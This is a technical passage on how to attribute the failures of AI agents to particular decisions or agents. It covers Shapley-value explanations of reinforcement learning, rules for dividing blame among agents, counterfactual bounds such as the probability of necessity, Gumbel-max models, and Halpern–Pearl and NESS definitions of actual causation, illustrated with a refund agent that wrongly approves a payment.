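Research on reinforcement learning contained a similar confusion. Several groups had applied Shapley values to an agent's value function, treating the features of a state, such as the agent's coordinates on a map, as the players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that the results explain the value function's predictions and may be unrelated to how well the agent performs.

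Their counterexample is a small grid in which the best move is always north. The agent can expect a total reward of 8 from either square in the bottom row and 9 from either square in the row above. Someone who doesn't know where the agent is would predict 8.5. Learning that it is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not its other coordinate is known, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But if the agent couldn't see which row it was in, it would still go north and earn 8, so seeing the row contributes nothing to its performance.

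Noughts and crosses produces the opposite error. A perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the value function is zero in every position, and every square gets a Shapley value of zero. Yet when the opponent is about to complete a line, the player has to see the opponent's two marks to block it.

SVERL, the framework that Beechey and colleagues propose, therefore uses different games for different questions. In the game that explains behaviour, v(S) is the probability that the agent takes a given action when it knows only the features in S. In the game that explains performance, v(S) is the agent's expected reward if it acts on those features alone in the state being explained and normally everywhere else. The 2025 paper calls performance "outcomes" and adds prediction as a third game. Each game needs a way to fill in the unknown features. For behaviour, SVERL averages the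 agent's policy over the states the agent visits that match the known features.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three games with a self-driving car at a junction, where a sign gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). The car turns right, but the road to the left is the same length.

| What the shares explain | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The choice to turn right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
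| The total reward | 0 | 0 |
| An observer's prediction of the reward | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign affects what the car does but not how well it performs. It also lowers the prediction, because the car sees this sign only when it is still far from its destination. Even the first row depends on an assumption about what the car would do without the direction. If it would turn at random, the direction gets the whole 0.50.

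Performance shares can also be negative. In a taxi simulation, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger made the agent perform worse, because it was then more likely to drive there with an empty taxi. SVERL explains how an agent uses information in one state, so it can't identify which step ruined a run. But its main lesson also applies to steps. Anyone who reports a Shapley value has to say what v measures, because the same formula can divide up a forecast, a choice or a result.

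### Sharing blame among agents

When several agents work together, the players can be the agents themselves. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares five rules for dividing blame among them. The total to divide is the gap between the team's expected reward and the best it could have achieved. For every group of agents, the rules use the amount the team would gain if that group switched to its best policies and the others didn't change. This kind of blame differs from the degrees of responsibility that other researchers derive from actual causes.

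Under marginal contribution, each agent's blame equals what could have been gained if it alone had changed its decisions. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over all orders in which agents could be added to a group, and the Banzhaf index averages it over all groups with equal weight. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without assigning any group more than it could have gained by itself. Average participation, a new rule, divides each group's possible gain equally among the members who make a difference in at least one group, then averages the shares over all groups.

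In one of their experiments, four agents all choose the wrong action in a task where the team succeeds if enough of them choose the right one. The definitions imply the following totals, where 1 means the total blame equals the loss.

| Rule | One agent is enough | Two are needed | All four are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 |
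| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

Only the Shapley value always assigns blame that adds up to exactly the loss, but it can give an agent more blame for switching to a better policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a rule performance-monotonic if an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the team, given what the others do. They prove that no rule can have this property and also distribute the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally and give no blame to agents who never make a difference.

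They demonstrate the conflict with two agents that steer one figure through a grid. The second agent can overrule the first but incurs a penalty for doing so, and it plans with a model of the first agent's behavior. Performance is best when that model is accurate, but the Shapley value assigns the second agent less blame when the model is inaccurate. Marginal contribution and average participation assign it the least blame when the model is accurate. In general, though, average participation guarantees only a weaker form of the property, and it leaves part of the loss unassigned.

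Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no rule is best for every purpose. If blame affects how agents are trained or rewarded, it is a serious problem when a rule can give an agent more blame for improving. This matters less to an engineer who only wants to explain a past failure and may care more that the shares of blame add up to the whole loss.

A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the effect of a single action instead. In its simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. A different treatment at step 10 would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. To find out why, the paper keeps the original treatment at step 10 but has the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have following the different one. This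 alone raises the chance of success by about 37 percentage points, which Shapley values divide between the clinician and the AI. The remaining 45 points come from how the different treatment would have changed the patient's condition.

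## What would have happened in this particular run

A gambler bets on heads, and the coin lands on tails. A bet on tails would have won, because the bet has no effect on the coin. But someone who tested this by rerunning the evening with a bet on tails would win only half the time, since every rerun tosses the coin again.

Reruns of the refund agent have the same limitation. When an engineer forces the agent to look up the rules and then lets it continue, it refuses the refund 70% of the time. But these reruns use new random draws at step 2, while a counterfactual keeps the draws from the actual run and changes only one decision. In the actual run, the agent skipped the rules and approved the refund. With the same draws, it might have approved the refund even after looking them up.

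### Inferring the luck

Pearl evaluates counterfactuals in three stages, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose a single random number U₂, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determines the agent's second step. The agent approves if U₂ is below 0.6 when it has skipped looking up the rules, or below 0.3 when it has looked them up.

Abduction infers the noise from what happened. The agent skipped the rules and approved, so U₂ must have been below 0.6, and every value in that range is equally likely. Action changes the decision, here by setting K = 0 so that the agent looks up the rules. Prediction recomputes the run with the inferred noise. The agent now approves only if U₂ is below 0.3, which is true for half of the possible values, so the look-up would have prevented this failure with probability 0.5.

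A rerun leaves out the first stage and lets U₂ fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives 0.7. The two figures are consistent. Of all the runs that skip the rules, 60% end in a refund, and a look-up would have prevented half of those refunds. The other 40% end in a refusal and would have done so with a look-up too. The overall chance of a refusal with a look-up is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. That figure is right for runs that skip the rules as a group, but too high for the ones that failed, where the chance is 0.5.

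### What the approval rates leave open

The answer of 0.5 depends on the assumption that one number determines the agent's choice in both situations, and the approval rates don't show that it does.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study what data can establish without such an assumption. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without some event, given that both did occur. For the skipped look-up this is

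PN = P(Y_{K=0} = 0 | K = 1, Y = 1)

Whatever its source, the agent's luck in a run is one of four kinds, defined by what the agent would do in each situation. The table shows three ways runs could be divided among these kinds.

| With this luck, the agent | One number for both situations | Separate numbers | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves either way | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Approves only if it skips the rules | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
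| Approves only if it looks them up | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Refuses either way | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

In each column, the agent approves 60% of the time after skipping the rules (the first two rows) and 30% of the time after looking them up (the first and third rows). In the last column, it approves after a look-up only when U₂ is above 0.7, so no value of U₂ leads to approval in both situations. The rerun figure of 0.7 is correct only in the middle column, where the luck in one situation is independent of the luck in the other.

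The bounds follow from the first row. Call its share q. The probability of necessity is (0.6 − q)/0.6, because 0.6 of the runs that skip the rules end in approval and q of them would have done so anyway. The share q can't exceed 0.3, the approval rate after a look-up, and it can be as low as 0. So the probability of necessity lies between 0.5 and 1. In general, if the failure rate is p₁ with the event and p₀ without it,

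max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

which for the refund agent gives max(0, 1 − 0.3/0.6) = 0.5 and min(1, 0.7/0.6) = 1. This version assumes no confounding, which holds here because the agent tosses a coin at step 1. Tian and Pearl show that no one can tighten the bounds without stronger assumptions.

More reruns cannot narrow the interval. Each rerun shows what the agent does after either skipping the rules or looking them up, but never both with the same random draws. A million reruns would give very precise estimates of the 0.6 and 0.3 rates, but those rates determine only the ends of the interval.

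Courts have faced the same problem in toxic exposure cases, where they must decide whether the exposure "more probably than not" caused an illness. They have often required that exposure more than double the risk. Tian and Pearl point out that this rule is conservative. Without confounding, the probability that the exposure caused the illness is at least 1 minus the inverse of the risk ratio, so a ratio above 2 guarantees a probability above 0.5. But the probability may be well above 0.5 even when the ratio is smaller. Skipping the look-up exactly doubles the refund agent's failure rate, so it would narrowly miss the courts' threshold, although it may have been necessary for every one of these failures.

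Knowing more about the run can narrow the bounds even when more reruns would not. Suppose half the customers are angry. With an angry customer, the agent always approves after skipping the rules and approves 40% of the time after looking them up. With a calm customer, it approves 20% of the time either way. The overall rates are still 0.6 and 0.3. If the customer in the failed run was angry, the probability of necessity is exactly 0.6, because the agent always approves in that situation after skipping the rules, so the approval gives no information about chance factors in the run. If the customer was calm, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the rates don't narrow the probability at all. Across all failed runs in which the agent skipped the rules, the interval shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.67. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds from measurements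 of this kind, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which.

For language-model agents, the interval is often narrow. An engineer can save all the text the model had before a decision, and given that text, many models give one action nearly all the probability. A rerun then gives nearly the right answer. The difficulty is greatest when the model could easily have chosen a different action.

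### The Gumbel-max model

Many steps have more than two possible results, which allows far more ways to connect the luck in one situation with the luck in another. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example in which an action has four possible results, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the second one occurs. A different action would have changed the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, but which result it would have produced in this run depends on how the luck under the two actions is connected.

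One could divide a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per result and let a random number pick the segment, as U₂ does for the refund agent. The number must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.50. With the different action, that range belongs to the third result, so the third result would have occurred. This answer is strange because the different action makes the third result less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. If the fourth result comes before the third on the line, the answer changes to the fourth. Both orderings fit any possible data equally well.

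Oberst and Sontag rule out the strange answer with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of result i with the actual action, and p′ᵢ its probability with the different one. If i occurred, then another result j could have occurred instead only if

p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ

The change of action must favour j over the result that actually occurred. In the example, the ratio is 1 for the second result, 0.83 for the third and 2.5 for the fourth, so only the second and fourth are possible answers.

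Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives every result j its own random number gⱼ and selects the result for which

log pⱼ + gⱼ

is largest. Each gⱼ equals −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is evenly spread between 0 and 1. Numbers of this form follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and they make the model select each result with exactly the right probability. To answer a counterfactual question, one draws many sets of g's that would have produced the actual result, swaps in the new probabilities, and counts how often each result now comes out on top.

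The refund agent's approval involves only two g's, and only their difference affects the choice, so a single number again determines what happens in both situations. The probability of necessity is therefore 0.5, the lowest value the data allow. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that with two options, stability implies monotonicity. Here, monotonicity means that there is no random draw for which the agent would approve if it looked up the rules but not otherwise. This is plausible but could be false, because an agent might read about an exception in the rules and misapply it. If 5% of runs were ones where the agent would approve only after looking up the rules, the probability of necessity would be 0.58.

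Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish their model from others with the same probabilities. They knew of no other model that satisfies stability and works for any set of probabilities, but they had not proved that none exists. Stability also allows some odd answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes a system that could have moved to state A, B or C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and moved to B. From a different starting point, it would have moved to A with probability 0.4 or to C with probability 0.6. Given the observed move to B, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of C to 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this hard to justify, because C was possible in the actual run and did not occur.

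A counterfactual also inherits every error in the probabilities it starts from, so a wrong counterfactual can lead to the records that expose those errors. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, but hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Standard methods for evaluating a policy from old data rated it above the simulated doctors' policy, although it was worse. They then computed what would have happened to each patient under the new policy and picked out the 10% who had died but supposedly would have lived. The model wrongly predicted a quick discharge for one of these patients, whose full record showed dangerously low glucose when the new policy would have stopped treatment.

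### Searching for a better sequence of actions

The same machinery can search for the changes that would have helped most. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best alternative to an observed sequence of actions that differs from it in at most k places. They first use the Gumbel-max model to infer the luck at every step, which gives a new set of transition probabilities for each moment of the run. The search then works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the best total reward one can expect from state s with r steps left and c changes still allowed. It is the larger of two quantities:

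- the reward for the action actually taken, plus the expected value of h(s′, r − 1, c)
- the reward for the best other action, plus the expected value of h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

where s′ is the next state. The second option uses up one of the allowed changes.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to records of 73 people in therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were 11 possible themes for a weekly session. With up to three themes changed, the expected outcome improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient it improved by 9.5%, mainly by replacing sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on becoming more active, around the time the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial thought this advice was sensible.

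The estimates are less reliable than that anecdote suggests. Therapists choose themes in response to many things that a five-level score leaves out, which may confound the transition probabilities. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model.

A sequence of actions that would have gone better isn't necessarily one the decision-maker should have chosen. The search uses the outcomes of chance events, which nobody could have known in advance, so it can find improvements even on a run in which every action was the best available at the time. The gambler should have bet on tails only in the sense that the bet would have won.

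### Reporting a range instead of a number

An analyst who doesn't want to commit to one model can report the range of answers across all acceptable models. Until recently, computing that range required an optimisation whose size grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Lally and colleagues replaced it with short formulas, which ran 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max method in their tests.

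To keep the ranges narrow enough to be useful, they assume stability for the observed result and add their own condition, that observing a result can't make it less likely in the counterfactual. For the refund agent's approval, their formulas put the probability of necessity between 0.5 and 0.7, with the Gumbel-max answer at one end and the rerun figure at the other. The conditions rule out the table's opposed column, because there the agent's approval would count as evidence that it would have refused after a look-up.

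The width of the ranges depends on how random the system is. The average width was 0.08 in a small grid world with little randomness, but 0.55 in a more random version. A range that wide leaves most counterfactual questions about single steps unanswered.

Lally and colleagues also searched for alternative policies that do well even under the least favourable acceptable model. In the sepsis simulator, these policies achieved an average worst-case reward of 1,660, compared with −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. The comparison favours their method, which optimises this worst case, but it still shows how much can depend on the choice of model. Checking average results doesn't reveal this dependence. When they used counterfactuals to estimate the average reward of a different policy, the Gumbel-max estimate was close to the true value. Any model with the right transition probabilities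 should come close, because individual counterfactuals average out to the rerun result, as they did for the refund agent.

Analysts usually have to estimate the transition probabilities, which adds a second source of uncertainty. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) cover both sources in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* and show which one more data can reduce. In one grid world, they calculated how much reward a better policy would have earned in past runs. The true average was 333.

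| Data behind the probabilities | Average range |
|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 to 398 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 to 392 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 to 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 to 387 |

The first three ranges shrink towards the last one, but no further.

Lally and colleagues use these ranges to find the smallest number of changed actions that guarantees a given expected reward under every acceptable model. Under the Gumbel-max model, fewer changes often appeared to be enough. The number also depends on what counts as a better outcome. In one run, an agent walked into a fire. If its second action had been changed so that it turned back towards the start, it would have avoided the fire most of the time but never reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the best plan corrected the step that led into the fire, and the agent then reached the goal more than 60% of the time.

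### Counterfactual text

Language models seem to offer a way around this, because their randomness comes from a random number generator that an engineer can control. A model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate program, the sampler, picks one. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built a sampler that uses the Gumbel-max rule and saves the state of the random number generator at every token. To find out what the model would have written after a different word, they change the word and continue generating with the saved randomness.

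In one illustration, a model's output is that its favourite colour is blue and that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with new random numbers, the continuation may be a question about the user's favourite colour. If the model reuses the random numbers saved from the original run, the continuation is that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the form of the original sentence. Restarting the generator from the same seed isn't enough, because the first part of the answer is now input rather than output, so the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens.

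If nobody saved the randomness, it can still be inferred from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does this to show how a given sentence would have read if the model had been different.

With saved randomness, the refund question would have a definite yes-or-no answer. But that answer depends partly on the sampler, because another sampler with the same probabilities could give the opposite answer for the same run, and the agents would be indistinguishable in use. An engineer who wants to know whether the look-up makes the agent more careful learns little from the choice of sampler. The method also has practical problems. Common settings that exclude unlikely tokens can break the stability condition. The saved randomness is also tied to positions in the text, so if the agent looks up the rules and writes two extra sentences, the random draw that originally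 produced "approve" may now produce a comma.

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) raise the deeper objection that the same token can mean different things in different contexts. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual asked about is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Token-based counterfactuals make option 2 more likely, even though the agent's actual choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues label each action with its meaning, such as cautious or brave, infer the luck at that level, and then choose an action that fits.

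They tested this on short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, an older language model, after altering the model's internal representation of gender. The most likely profession changed in 40% of the token-based counterfactuals and in 4% of theirs. A low figure was expected, because they had set their method to preserve the profession. The result confirms that the method works as designed, but someone still has to decide which features of an action count as the agent's luck and should carry over to the counterfactual.

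### Effects that travel through agents and through the environment

Once a counterfactual shows that a different action would have helped, the next thing to ask is how. In the sepsis example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, 37 of the 82 percentage points gained came from later decisions and the rest from the patient's condition. Behind this split is a comparison of three outcomes, all with the luck inferred from the actual run. If y is the actual outcome, Y_new the outcome with the different treatment, and Y_hybrid the outcome of a hybrid run that combines the original treatment with the later decisions that would have followed the different one, then

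E[Y_new] − y = (E[Y_hybrid] − y) + (E[Y_new] − E[Y_hybrid])

The first bracket is the part that travels through later decisions, and the second is the part that travels through the patient's condition.

If we measured the second part by changing the treatment and holding all later decisions as they were, the two parts would not always add up to the total, because later decisions can have different effects in a changed environment.

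In a grid-world experiment, a language model plans for two actors that fetch and deliver coloured objects. Crossing a coloured cell incurs a random penalty, which is much smaller if the actor is carrying an object of the same colour. In the actual run, both actors deliver pink objects. In the counterfactual, the second actor disobeys and picks up a green one, so the planner sends it through the green cells to the green delivery point. The total reward rises from 183.2 to 199.0 in the paper's sample runs. In the hybrid run, the actor takes the green route but incurs the penalties for a pink object, which average 40 per cell instead of 10. The part of the effect that goes through the agents therefore lowers the reward, but the part that goes through the environment raises it by more.

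The Shapley value assigns the agents' part entirely to the second actor and none to the planner, even though the planner changed its instruction. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that the planner can't affect the environment directly. The method fixes each actor's later moves in advance, so a new instruction can't change them and the planner necessarily gets zero. Judging whether the planner reacted well to the disobedience would require a different calculation.

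The larger test used 600 failed runs from the sepsis simulator and 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The effects through the clinician alone and through the AI alone did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%, which is the reason for using Shapley values. The simulated clinician's share of the credit fell as the clinician overrode the AI less often, and it reached zero when there were no overrides, as it should for an agent that never acts.

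Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the shares to assign blame. In the original example, the AI's later responses account for about a quarter of the effect. A clinician who had never worked with this AI could not have predicted those responses, and so might bear only 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10.

These precise figures depend on how the paper infers the luck. It assumes "noise monotonicity" instead of using the Gumbel-max model, so the possible results are put in some order and a single random number picks among them. Oberst and Sontag got their strange answer from the same arrangement along a line, and the order is just as arbitrary here. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis experiments with five other random orders and reached similar conclusions. But they compared averages over thousands of actions, so the shares for a single action, such as the clinician's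 73.5%, could still change with the order.

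## Which decision counts as the cause when several would have sufficed

The but-for test counts an event as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and torts. But the test can miss the cause, even when an engineer knows how every chance event in a run turned out. It fails in two variants of the refund run, which for now we assume involve no chance.

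In the double-approval case, two agents review a payment request separately, and the company pays if either approves it. Both wrongly approve it. If either agent had refused, the other's approval would still have released the money, so neither approval passes the but-for test.

In the nightly-script run, a single agent wrongly approves a refund and pays it at noon. At midnight, a script pays any request that is still open. The script has nothing to pay that night, but it would have paid the refund if the agent had refused. The agent's approval therefore fails the test too, even though the agent clearly paid the refund.

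If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, the law treats both as causes. If one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, only the first counts as a cause. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) discusses a 1902 Massachusetts case in which two noisy motorcycles passed a wagon on either side and the horse bolted. It would be absurd to conclude that neither motorcycle contributed just because either alone would have been enough. Wright thinks the but-for test identifies causes well but cannot rule one out.

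Describing the outcome more exactly can make the agent's approval count as a cause, but it can do the same for trivial decisions. Without the approval, the payment would have happened at midnight instead of noon, so the approval is a cause of the noon payment. But if the agent's greeting delayed everything by a second, the greeting is also a cause of the payment happening at that exact second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general objection that, with enough detail, everything seems to become a cause of everything else.

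### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more elaborate test in 2001. It defines an actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the 2015 version, a decision, or a set of decisions, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

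1. The decisions and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that holding them at their actual values and changing the decisions prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set of decisions meets the first two conditions.

If the second condition holds without fixing any other variables, it is the but-for test. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause.

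The nightly-script run has these equations, where A is the agent's approval and S is 1 if the script is switched on:

- M = A (the agent pays at noon if it approved)
- N = S × (1 − M) (the script pays at midnight if it is on and the agent has not paid)
- Y = 1 if M or N is 1 (the run is a failure if anyone pays)

In the actual run, A, S, M and Y are 1 and N is 0. Changing A to 0 makes N equal 1, so the money still goes out. But the script did not pay in the actual run, so the definition allows us to hold N at 0. Changing A to 0 then prevents the failure, which makes the approval an actual cause. The script is not a cause, because the agent pays at noon even if the script is switched off, whichever variables we hold fixed.

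The double approval has a simpler equation, in which Y is 1 if A₁ or A₂ is 1. Changing A₁ alone doesn't prevent the payment, and holding A₂ at its actual value of 1 guarantees the payment. Both approvals have to change to prevent it, so the actual cause is the pair, and each approval is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts.

These verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. If an engineer leaves out M and N and writes only that the company pays if the agent approves or the script is on, the nightly-script run has the same equation as the double approval, and the idle script becomes part of the cause. Adding detail can also change the verdict. Suppose the log of the double approval has separate fields for "approved by the first agent only", "approved by the second only" and "approved by both". Holding the two "only"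 fields at 0 makes each approval an actual cause by itself. Halpern considers this a merit, because including such fields suggests that the analyst cares how the payment came about. Engineers who log runs differently can therefore reach different verdicts on the same run.

### What may stay fixed and what counts as normal

The 2001 version also let an analyst set other variables to values they never had. If the analyst supposes that the second agent refused, the first agent's approval decides the outcome, so each approval is a cause in its own right. Many people would prefer that answer, but the same freedom produces bad ones. In a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, A loads a gun for B, who never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. If the analyst supposes that B fired and C did not, A's loading becomes a cause of the death. The 2005 revision blocked this result with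 an extra condition, and the 2015 version blocks it by allowing only actual values.

Halpern gives a case in which even the 2015 version's answer is debatable. One company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. The 2015 version makes only the larger polluter a cause. Under the older versions, whether the smaller one is also a cause depends on whether the larger could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms instead. Yet the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributor, and Halpern suggests handling such cases with degrees of blame.

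Other cases seem to require a notion of what is normal. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. All three versions make the antidote a cause of the survival because the poisoned coffee would have been deadly without it, even though there would have been no poison without the antidote. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from such problems that structural equations are not enough, and combined them with a theory of defaults. A later extension ignores imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. It therefore ignores the situation in which the assassin poisons coffee without an antidote, which contradicts the story, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

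For AI agents, someone has to decide what "normal" means. After skipping the rules, the refund agent approves 60% of requests and refuses 40%. If normal means usual, a refusal is less normal than the approval that occurred, so the extension would ignore the imagined refusal and the approval would not count as a cause. If normal means what the company's rules require, the refusal is more normal and the approval is a cause. The second reading fits debugging better, but it builds a judgement about correct behaviour into the definition of a cause.

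### A rival from the law

Lawyers have their own answer to the two fires, the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, building on the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

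In the double approval, the first agent's approval and a working payment system form a sufficient set. Without the approval, the set is no longer sufficient, so the approval is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second agent's approval. Each approval is therefore a full cause, whereas under Halpern's 2015 definition each is only part of one. In the nightly-script run, the agent's approval is a cause for the same reason. The script is not a cause, because any sufficient set containing it would also have to include a request still open at midnight, and no request was open then.

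NESS also covers events that were neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. Wright describes a New York case in which 26 mills discharged sewage into a creek and created a stench, though each discharged too little to do harm alone. The court wrote, "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it." Under NESS, each mill is a cause because it is a necessary element of a set of just enough mills to produce the stench.

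In 2008 Halpern gave conditions under which a definition motivated by NESS agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition, and all the examples he and Pearl had considered meet those conditions. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* combines the two approaches by requiring a cause to satisfy both NESS and a weak condition that it made a difference. For an engineer, the choice of definition matters most when several agents make the same mistake. Under NESS each mistake is a cause, while the 2015 definition shows that correcting only one of them would not have helped.

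### Agents that respond to each other

Agents in a team usually act on what the others have done, which creates new difficulties. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied these difficulties in a standard model where several agents act under uncertainty and each sees only part of the situation. They treat each run as a structural causal model and assume that the noise is known. An agent's "information state" is everything it bases its next action on.

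Fixing the refund agent's noise settles whether the skipped look-up was an actual cause. If a single number U₂ determines the approval, as before, the skip was an actual cause when U₂ was between 0.3 and 0.6, but not when it was below 0.3.

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that existing definitions don't account for the conditions under which agents decide. One of their examples has the same structure as the nightly script. An assassin poisons a drink at the first opportunity and would have done so at the next if the drink were still clean. Under the but-for test applied to sets of actions, poisoning the drink the first time and not poisoning it the second time are together a cause of death. Calling the second choice a cause is odd, since the assassin made it only because the drink was already poisoned.

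The Halpern–Pearl definition handles that example but not one in which a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. Suppose the bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poison fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause. But the assassin would have poisoned the water if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Ranking situations by normality doesn't help, because if a world with the poison and antidote in the same drink is less normal than the actual one, the death has no cause under the definition.

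Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions whose joint change would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set belongs to the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the changed run. Otherwise it is a "contingency", which is held fixed while testing the cause. In the nightly-script run, the smallest set contains the approval and the script's inaction. After a refusal, the script would have found an open request. Its information would have been different, so its inaction is a contingency and the approval alone is the cause. In the bodyguard's case, changing the assassin's action is enough to prevent the outcome, so the bodyguard's action is not in the smallest set.

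To see how often the definitions differ, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game between two teams of two players. In games where a team made 12 decisions, the Halpern–Pearl definition usually included in a cause at least two decisions for which the player's information would have changed. The but-for test usually included at least three such decisions. So the definitions often differ in practice, though the researchers themselves proposed the standard for calling an answer wrong.

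The game also shows that a short run can have many causes. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, every player matched the value of the prize card in each round, yet there were 19 combinations of a cause, alternative actions and a contingency that would have given the team a win. Naming a single cause for such a result means choosing among many correct answers.

### Degrees of responsibility

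A definition of actual causes can also show how much each agent mattered. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure that Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt to sequences of decisions. For each cause and its contingency, agent i's degree of responsibility is

m / k

where k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency, and m is the number of agent i's actions in the cause. If there are several causes, the largest value counts.

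In the double approval, the cause consists of both agents' approvals, so each agent's degree is 1/2. If the company pays only when both agents approve, each approval is a cause by itself and each agent's degree is 1. The degrees then add up to 2, whereas Shapley shares always add up to the effect they divide. In the nightly-script run, the agent's degree is 1/2 because the contingency includes the script not acting, and the script's degree is 0.

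The formula can lower an agent's degree of responsibility because the agent would have repeated its mistake. Suppose there is no script, but the agent itself would have returned at midnight and paid any open request. The contingency then includes the agent's inaction at midnight, which reduces its degree to 1/2. An agent that paid at noon and would not have tried again has a degree of 1. To prevent this, Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own contingent actions out of k, which gives both agents a degree of 1.

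They also replace the largest value with a weighted average over all the causes, since being involved in many causes suggests power over the outcome. In the five-round draw, one player could have secured a win by playing any of three other cards in the first round, while the teammate had only two such cards. As the weights took more account of these alternatives, responsibility shifted towards the player with more of them. Correcting the older definitions also changed the degrees of responsibility considerably, by a total of 50% to 112% in the most extreme games, depending on the formula.

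### Why the search is slow

Testing a single decision under the 2015 definition may require trying every set of other variables to hold fixed, and each additional variable doubles the number of sets. Halpern proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no fast general method for solving it is known. The problem is harder under the earlier versions of the definition.

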